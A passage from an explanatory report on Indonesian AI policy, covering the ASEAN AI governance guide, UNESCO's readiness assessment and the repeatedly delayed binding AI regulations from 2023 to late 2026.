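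In a joint statement (ASEAN, 2024), the ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics as a "practical and implementable tool" for organisations and welcomed a proposal for a working group on AI governance, which would include early work on generative AI. Officials set up the group in Phnom Penh in March 2024, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, a page from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator.

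Indonesia helped to write the guide, but how much it contributed is unclear. InfoKomputer's *Indonesia dan Korsel Kompak Sukseskan Ajang AI Global Forum 2024* (2024) reported that Indonesia took part in formulating the guide and that the guide does not bind ASEAN's members. Teo, in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting*, said that Singapore had collaborated with its fellow members, and thanked each of them for its contributions. Her wording implies that Singapore led the work, and the guide's structure supports that, because its four governance headings are the same as those in Singapore's own model framework. The clearest Indonesian element is one of the guide's six case studies, which covers the Indonesian ride-hailing company Gojek. Two of the others describe Singapore government bodies.

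On 24 September 2024, Budi Arie told the ASEAN Cyber Resilience Forum in Jakarta that AI offered significant opportunities to detect cyber threats quickly and accurately (IndoConnect, 2024). He left the ministry less than a month later.

### The ASEAN guide and the circular

The ASEAN (2024) guide is a manual for organisations that design, develop or deploy AI. It sets out principles and then covers four areas of practice: internal governance, meaning who in an organisation is responsible for its AI; how far people should be involved in decisions made with AI's help; the management of operations; and communication with the people affected. Separate chapters make recommendations to national governments and to ASEAN as a whole. The annexes contain the six case studies and a template for assessing an AI system's risks.

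Its seven principles overlap with most of the circular's nine values.

| Principle in the ASEAN guide | Nearest value in the circular |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency, but only about data |
| Fairness and equity | Inclusivity; accessibility |
| Security and safety | Security |
| Human-centricity | Humanity |
| Privacy and data governance | Personal data protection |
| Accountability and integrity | Credibility and accountability |
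| Robustness and reliability | No close match; credibility asks for trustworthy information |
| No separate principle | Sustainable development and environment |
| No separate principle | Intellectual property |

Most AI ethics codes contain similar words, so the likeness doesn't prove that one text copied the other. ASEAN is also unlikely to have borrowed directly from the finished circular, because its file has 20 December 2023 in its name, one day after Budi Arie signed the circular.

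The circular and the guide differ more in what a company can do with them. The circular, in HBT's translation, forbids AI to be the sole determinant of decisions "concerning humanity", and companies have to work out which decisions that covers. Under the guide, companies choose a level of human involvement for AI-assisted decisions. A bank could use the guide's risk template for a loan-scoring program and then decide where to put a human reviewer. With only the circular, the bank would know that risk management mattered but would have no template for it.

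The guide was narrower in one respect, because it dealt with "traditional AI technologies" and excluded generative AI, as The National Law Review's *ASEAN Publishes Multipurpose AI Governance Guide* (2024) pointed out. It therefore left out the tools used to make the Suharto video, which had gone viral during an election campaign that was in its last weeks when the meeting took place. ASEAN extended the guide in January 2025, as The Phnom Penh Post reported in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*.

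Nezar usually spoke for the ministry about the guide. In InfoKomputer's *Indonesia Dorong Pendekatan Inklusif dalam Tata Kelola AI Global*, he described it as a result of intensive discussion within ASEAN. By then, members were at very different stages of AI governance. A bulletin from ASEAN (2024) that July listed six members with national AI policies and 25 governance initiatives in Singapore alone. A voluntary guide could accommodate these differences, but it left each government to decide how much of it to use.

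On 17 June 2026 Meutya Hafid called on ASEAN countries to develop a common framework for governing AI. She argued that unequal access to AI would widen the gaps within and between countries, and that deepfakes spread across borders. ANTARA News' *Indonesia calls for joint ASEAN AI framework to bridge digital divide* (2026) summarised Indonesia's approach as sovereign, interoperable and trusted. "Sovereign" means national control over data, computing capacity and AI models, while "interoperable" involves open standards and recognition across borders. These aims conflict, because countries that insist on their own controls make common rules harder to agree on. ANTARA did not report whether Meutya wanted the framework to be binding. Five months earlier, ministers meeting in Hanoi had welcomed a new regional digital masterplan and an ASEAN AI Safety Network, according to Twentytwo13's *Asean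 Digital Ministers’ Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030* (2026).

### UNESCO's assessment of Indonesia

Kominfo's other international project on AI was an assessment of Indonesia with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO issued a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. To help governments apply it, UNESCO developed the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a set of questions about a country's laws, institutions and society.

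Irakli Khodeli, who heads UNESCO's unit on the ethics of AI, explained the assessment method in *Unesco Launches Instrument for Assessment of a Country’s AI Readiness*, an article on the Indonesian election website Rumah Pemilu. Assessors might first ask whether a country has a personal data law or is preparing one, and then how well the law protects people and gives them control over their data. In mid-2024 Indonesia could answer yes to the first question because it had the PDP Law. The second was harder to answer because the law's compliance period was still running. According to the article, most earlier indices of AI readiness left out a country's legal framework and its social and cultural conditions.

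Kominfo and UNESCO launched the assessment in Jakarta on 27 May 2024. Nezar, speaking for the ministry, called it an opportunity to build comprehensive AI governance, according to VOI's *Accelerate AI Ethics Adoption, Kominfo And UNESCO Launch AI RAM In Indonesia*. InfoKomputer's *Percepat Adopsi Standar Etika AI, Kominfo dan UNESCO Luncurkan RAM* reported that the two organisations had planned to start in June but moved the launch forward so the ministry could finalise the work in September. Damazo-Santos (2024) reported in *Indonesia launches fast-tracked Unesco assessment of AI readiness* that an assessment usually takes six months.

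UNESCO handed over the report in South Jakarta on 4 October 2024, a little over four months after the launch and sixteen days before Budi Arie left office. Nezar said the report gave deep insight into the country's readiness on several dimensions, according to ANTARA News' *Kominfo-UNESCO selesaikan penilaian kesiapan Indonesia gunakan AI*. Budi Arie headed the ministry throughout the assessment, but in the reports of the launch and the hand-over, his deputy Nezar spoke for the government.

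UNESCO (2024) announced on 9 October that Indonesia was the first country in Southeast Asia to complete the assessment. OpenGov Asia's *AI Readiness* (2024) took this as a sign of regional leadership. Finishing first certainly shows speed and cooperation, but it does not necessarily show that Indonesia was the best prepared.

Slides published that October by PANDI (2024), the registry for Indonesia's .id internet domain, set out the government's mix of general and sectoral rules on AI. The ITE Law, the PDP Law and the circular applied across all industries, while bodies such as OJK covered their own sectors. The education ministry, also working with UNESCO, was still studying the use of AI in schools and universities.

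UNESCO released the full report in February 2025, the same week as the AI Action Summit in Paris (The Jakarta Post, *Are we ready for AI research in Indonesia*, 2025). Meutya, by then the minister, represented Indonesia at the summit. Nezar said that several countries, including some in ASEAN, had asked to hear about Indonesia's experience (ANTARA News, *Indonesia showcases readiness for AI at global summit in Paris*). He presented that experience again at a UNESCO forum in Bangkok on 25 June, in a session on how to use such assessments to build stronger institutions and skills (ANTARA News, *Indonesia shares AI-RAM insights at UNESCO Global Forum*, 2025).

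UNESCO's Khodeli said the Indonesian authorities had been "very serious" about the assessment, and praised the country for embracing AI's potential. He also raised several problems from the report, which The Jakarta Post's *RI on course for ethical AI despite capacity gaps, UNESCO says* (2025) summed up as gaps in capacity. UNESCO's assessment covered legislation too, and when Khodeli spoke, eighteen months after the circular, Indonesia still had no binding regulation written for AI.

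## The promise of a binding AI regulation and what became of it

### What Budi Arie promised in December 2023

Budi Arie made his promise in two steps, nine days apart. On 13 December 2023, before he had settled the form of the ethics guideline, he called it "just a starter to wait for the next development" and said the government would adjust its legal level, according to Tempo. These remarks did not commit him to a binding rule. He wanted to learn from countries that already had such guidelines, particularly in Europe, and he said Indonesia could not simply reject AI but had to minimize the harm.

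He went further at the circular's launch on 22 December, saying the ministry would soon "start to prepare a legally binding AI regulation", in the translation by Antara (2023). In the slightly more cautious Indonesian wording in InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur AI*, the ministry would begin "taking steps to prepare" one. But VOI's *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding* quoted him at the same press conference as saying "we are drafting a legally binding regulation", so it was unclear whether drafting had started. None of the three reports gives a deadline.

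He also spoke sometimes of a binding regulation, which he hoped would give legal certainty to people who develop and use AI, and sometimes of a full law, to which he called the circular a "bridge". He expected the ministry's existing studies to speed up discussion with the DPR, but he said the law had to wait until voters had chosen a new parliament. The government could then propose it for the Prolegnas, the list of bills that parliament plans to take up. In the meantime, the ministry would watch how society and the technology developed. The election was a fair reason to delay a law, but not a ministerial regulation, which Budi Arie could sign without parliament.

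### Ten months without a text

On 19 January 2024, his deputy, Nezar Patria, said he aimed to have a ministerial regulation that year, before President Widodo's term ended in October (Juwita, 2024, *Indonesia looking to introduce binding AI regulation this year*). He saw it as a stepping stone to a law, which would take longer because of the procedures involved. Ten days later, Republika's *Kominfo Pushes for Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2024) reported that the research agency BRIN was still drafting its own presidential regulation on AI. The ministry and BRIN were therefore planning separate general rules of different legal rank.

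Budi Arie continued to speak about regulation in general terms. Rizal's *Tata Kelola Jadi Kunci Terpenting Inovasi dan Memaksimalkan Potensi AI*, an undated article apparently from early 2024, reports that Budi Arie surveyed foreign models: the American executive order on AI, the European Union's AI Act and China's interim measures on generative AI. He presented the circular as Indonesia's response to the same problem.

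On 19 April, Budi Arie received Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, whose institute advises governments. VOI's *Welcoming Tony Blair, The Minister Of Communication And Information Asks For Support* reported that Budi Arie asked the institute to help decide which rules would suit Indonesia. Fachrizal's *Kominfo Gandeng Tony Blair untuk Bikin Regulatory Framework AI* reported him as saying that Indonesia had no regulatory framework for AI, only a circular and ethical guidelines. He said AI had to be safe, ethical and trusted, which required "adequate or comprehensive" regulation.

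The ministry announced on 23 April that it was starting to draft rules on AI governance, according to *Announced Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill* (2024), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. Four months earlier, VOI had quoted the minister as saying that drafting was under way. Budi Arie said the drafters would draw on other countries' best practice and UNESCO's readiness assessment. VOI's *Kominfo Explores RAM To Create AI Governance Regulations In Indonesia* also reported that he counted the ITE Law, the PDP Law and the circular as "horizontal" rules, which apply to every industry, alongside "vertical" rules for single sectors. *Indonesia looking at 'blend' of EU, US approaches to AI regulation* (Damazo-Santos, 2024) reported that he was considering a mixture of European and American methods.

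These are his last known statements on the subject as minister. His aim had not changed since December, when he promised new binding rules, but by April he was describing it differently. He now counted two existing laws and his own non-binding circular as the general part of the system, and he had still not publicly chosen a form or date for what would be added to it.

On 6 May Nezar set another date, saying that the government was preparing either a ministerial or a presidential regulation, which should be ready before the change of government, and that a law would follow. The regulation would define AI in more detail and bind companies more firmly than the circular, according to Kompas' *The Government will issue a Presidential Regulation and Ministerial Regulation* (2024). Nezar planned to show industry and academics the draft once it was complete. At the same event, Wahyudi Djafar of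 ELSAM said he wanted the regulation to include general principles, support for industry, categories of risk, and a decision on which institutions would be responsible.

By 3 September Nezar was aiming for October, though the ministry still had not decided between the two forms (VOI's *Kominfo Still Considers A Suitable Approach For AI Advanced Regulations*). He said the rule was still under study and needed discussion with experts and companies, according to InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Bakal Hadirkan Peraturan Menteri Penggunaan AI di Indonesia*. With less than seven weeks of the government's term left, an October rule was hardly realistic. On 2 October, Nezar instead stressed to reporters that both the circular and any future law put innovation first, and that existing laws could already restrain AI's bad effects though they were not written for AI (InfoKomputer (2024)).

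Budi Arie left office on 20 October without issuing a general regulation on AI. The ministry had reported plans and studies, but no completed draft is known from his term. No official explanation is known either, but the ministry's statements suggest several causes. It had tied the drafting to UNESCO's assessment, which it received only on 4 October. It also wanted a round of consultation, which could not begin without a draft. Above all, it had not decided whether the minister or the president should sign the regulation. There was a good argument for the president, because AI is used in fields that the ministry did not control. But the ministry already knew this in December 2023, and it could have issued a narrower ministerial regulation while it worked on a broader text.

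### Meutya Hafid's deadlines

On 4 December 2024, Budi Arie's successor, Meutya Hafid, said that the government would regulate AI when it judged Indonesians and their infrastructure to be ready, so that the rules would not hold back development (VOI). But on 13 January 2025 she said, "Within three months, we will create the regulation". Ghifari (2025), in *Indonesia vows to complete AI regulation in three months*, reported that Nezar would lead the work. The deadline passed in mid-April without a regulation.

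The project had meanwhile grown into two documents, a national AI roadmap and a set of rules on ethics. Nezar wanted presidential regulations because they could apply to all institutions, as he explained in VOI's *Komdigi Prepares Presidential Decree For More Binding AI Regulations*. This choice settled the question that had held up Kominfo in 2024, but the ministry could no longer finish the project alone.

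Komdigi began with a white paper on the roadmap. It set priorities for 2025 to 2029 and was meant to put the 2020 national strategy into practice, according to the OECD policy database entry *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026). Fitrianggraeni and Putri, writing for a law firm, reported that 443 task force members from government, universities and industry took part in the consultation on the white paper and the ethics guideline. Nezar had hoped to close the public discussion by the end of July 2025. The ministry extended it to 29 August, but he still expected a draft in September (VOI's *AI Presidential Decree Is Expected To Strengthen Regulations* (2025)). He told The Jakarta Post that he wanted the entire legal process finished by the end of the year (*AI regulations slated for this year amid talent, investment shortage*).

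In late September the ministry was preparing for "harmonisation", when the government checks a draft against other rules, according to Antara's *Indonesia's AI regulation set for harmonization in late September* (2025). A month later Meutya postponed the roadmap's launch to early 2026. Juwita (2025) pointed out in *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move* that the ministry had already missed targets of mid-2025 and October. Meutya said officials had debated which aspects of AI to regulate first and chosen ethics, safety and security. She also advised public institutions not to use AI until they had internal rules for it.

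Early 2026 also passed without a signed regulation. On 22 June, Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026) reported that the roadmap regulation was awaiting President Prabowo's signature. That week Komdigi was reported to have sent both drafts to the State Secretariat, the office that handles documents for the president. Juwita (2026), in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, added that American technology companies were pressuring the government. Meutya had said eight months earlier that the roadmap was already with the Secretariat, so it had probably gone back for revision.

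On 28 July Nezar said that the ministries had finished their review and that only the president's approval was missing. He also said that a comprehensive AI law would follow and would fit together with the PDP Law, the ITE Law and planned cybersecurity legislation, according to MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026). In November the law firm Morrison Foerster still listed Budi Arie's circular as the interim national framework for AI ethics. By early December 2026 there was still no report that Prabowo had signed either regulation.

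### What the president has been asked to sign

The roadmap draft is mostly a plan for using AI in government from 2026 to 2029. Reuters, which saw the text, reported that it would use AI in Prabowo's free school meals programme to design regional menus, monitor kitchen hygiene and detect irregularities. Other uses include health checks and screening for tuberculosis. According to the draft, AI could add 12 per cent to GDP by 2030. Article 9 would create a national task force, led by the communications minister, to monitor the plan and prevent overlapping rules, according to Fitrianggraeni and Putri. They also describe a "sovereign AI fund" run mainly by Danantara, the state investment agency, and a requirement that investors in strategic projects plan for training local staff.

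The ethics draft is closer to what Budi Arie promised. Nandini, the legal drafter at Komdigi, said its purpose was the safe and responsible development and use of AI. According to Reuters, government bodies would have to report AI risks, including the misuse of biometric data, violations of intellectual property and deepfakes. Nezar described the wider plan at a conference on 6 August 2026, as reported in *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems* (Kurniawan, 2026). Systems that affect the public would need meaningful human oversight and algorithms that can be explained and audited. Developers of high-risk systems would have to assess risks from the design stage, disclose information about their models, notify users and label AI-generated content.

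These duties would fill several gaps in the circular, including those on risk assessment and labelling. A duty to notify "users" might also give the rejected job applicants from Papua, in the earlier example, a right to learn that a program had made the decision, but only if the final text counts them as users, and not just the supermarket chain that bought the program.

Enforcement would still be weak. Juwita reported in October 2025 that the presidential regulation would contain no penalties, because only a law can impose them. Heru Sutadi, who directs the Indonesian ICT Institute, said the government would have to punish misuse of AI under the ITE Law and the PDP Law. The PDP Law then still lacked its implementing regulations and supervisory body, three years after parliament passed it.

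### A bill for parliament

On 17 November 2026, Commission I, the DPR committee responsible for communications, asked for an AI bill in the 2027 Prolegnas. Its deputy chairman, Dave Laksono, said Indonesia was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore, and further behind Europe and the United States (Putra, 2026, *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*). Singapore is an odd example to use in arguing for a law, since its best-known AI frameworks are voluntary.

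Commission I was still working on bills about cybersecurity and broadcasting, and it left the legislation body, Baleg, to judge how urgent the AI bill was. Baleg's chairman, Bob Hasan, said the bill could go on the short-term list if it had an academic draft, the study that explains why a law is needed and what it should contain. Without one, he thought it belonged on the medium-term list, which Dave said he could accept. Budi Arie had predicted in 2023 that a law would reach the Prolegnas after the election, but two years into the new parliament's term, its members were still discussing whether to include one.

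### Two narrower rules that did arrive

Two ministers have issued binding rules on parts of the subject. Komdigi's Regulation No. 15 of 2025, in force since 22 October 2025, covers companies licensed for AI-based programming under KBLI 62015. According to Morrison Foerster, they must do four things:

- adopt internal policies on data and AI ethics
- meet set standards of competence in AI and data science
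- tell the public about their technological innovations, within the limits of privacy and other law
- report to the ministry every year on data management, security and governance

The first duty already existed under Kominfo's 2021 regulation. The annual report is more useful, because the circular required no documents and the ministry no longer has to ask companies what they are doing. But the new regulation covers the same narrow group as before, leaving out banks and shops that only buy AI systems. It also uses an outdated code for AI programming, which the 2025 edition of the business classification changed to 62194.

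The Trade Ministry's Regulation No. 19 of 2026, in force since 8 June 2026, covers businesses that use or make AI for online commerce. They must tell customers when AI has generated, displayed, recommended or promoted a product or service. They must also ensure that information from AI is accurate and take responsibility for it. Platform operators must also have internal controls proportionate to the risk and a way for people to complain about AI-generated information or have it corrected. The circular also called for trustworthy information, but it gave misled customers no way to seek a remedy.

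Together, the two regulations turn some of the circular's values into duties. They would do little for the rejected job applicants. The company that sold the scoring program would have to report to Komdigi each year, but the trade regulation covers the sale of goods and services, not hiring.

### How fast to regulate

In January 2024, Juwita reported that analysts were already calling the guidelines toothless and wanted the government to concentrate on concrete measures. The next month, Haryanto suggested that Indonesia borrow the EU's risk categories while considering how AI could help sectors such as health and trade, and small businesses in particular. Impatience grew as the state promoted AI. Komdigi opened an AI centre with Nvidia and Cisco in July 2025, and experts then warned that the government was developing AI too quickly and safeguards too slowly (Suhenda, 2025, *Slow regulation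 raises concerns over Indonesia's AI push*). Heru wanted a dedicated AI law.

Ahmad Budiman, an analyst at the DPR's research service, was more concerned about coordination. He argued that without a common direction, each organisation would build AI to its own standards and nobody would be sure of the law (Budiman (2026), in *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia*). He also pointed to Komdigi's temporary block on the chatbot Grok, which people had used to make pornographic content. The Grok case supports both sides. Existing powers were of some use, since the government could act without an AI regulation, but it did so only after the harm had happened. A duty to assess risks beforehand might have prevented some of that harm.

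The argument for waiting came mainly from the ministry. Meutya wanted people and infrastructure to be ready first. Nezar feared that uniform rules would stifle harmless uses of AI while failing to control dangerous ones, and he noted that investors look at a country's regulations before investing. Budi Arie's reason, in December 2023, was that the technology was still changing. This had some merit, because a regulation written in early 2024 would probably have dealt mostly with generated text and images, while in August 2026 Nezar was most concerned about AI agents, which carry out transactions by themselves. In November, Komdigi was preparing a further regulation on attacks by AI agents, according to CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026).

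Meutya's argument about readiness is weaker. Infrastructure matters a great deal for building AI, but consumers need protection whether or not their country has its own data centres. Indonesians were already using foreign systems, and Derwin Suhartono, a professor of AI at Bina Nusantara University, told Reuters that the country might remain a consumer of them. The government was also already planning to use AI in school meals and health screening.

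Dave Laksono also criticized the roadmap's content in May 2026, a month before the press reported that the draft was on its way to the president. He called it too general and its funding unclear, and complained that AI safety was not one of its main pillars (DPR RI (2026)). He doubted that one minister could coordinate so many ministries, and asked whether the plan would make Indonesia a serious player or just an "orderly" user of other countries' AI. Wahyudi, who was outside the government when he called for stronger rules in 2023, wrote parts of the roadmap regulation and told Reuters that Meta, IBM and Microsoft had also contributed to the text.

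Labelling was one middle course between a comprehensive framework and nothing. Nezar had spoken in favour of it at the circular's launch, and it did not depend on data centres or a new parliament. The Trade Ministry made it compulsory for online commerce in June 2026, while Komdigi's general version was still unsigned.
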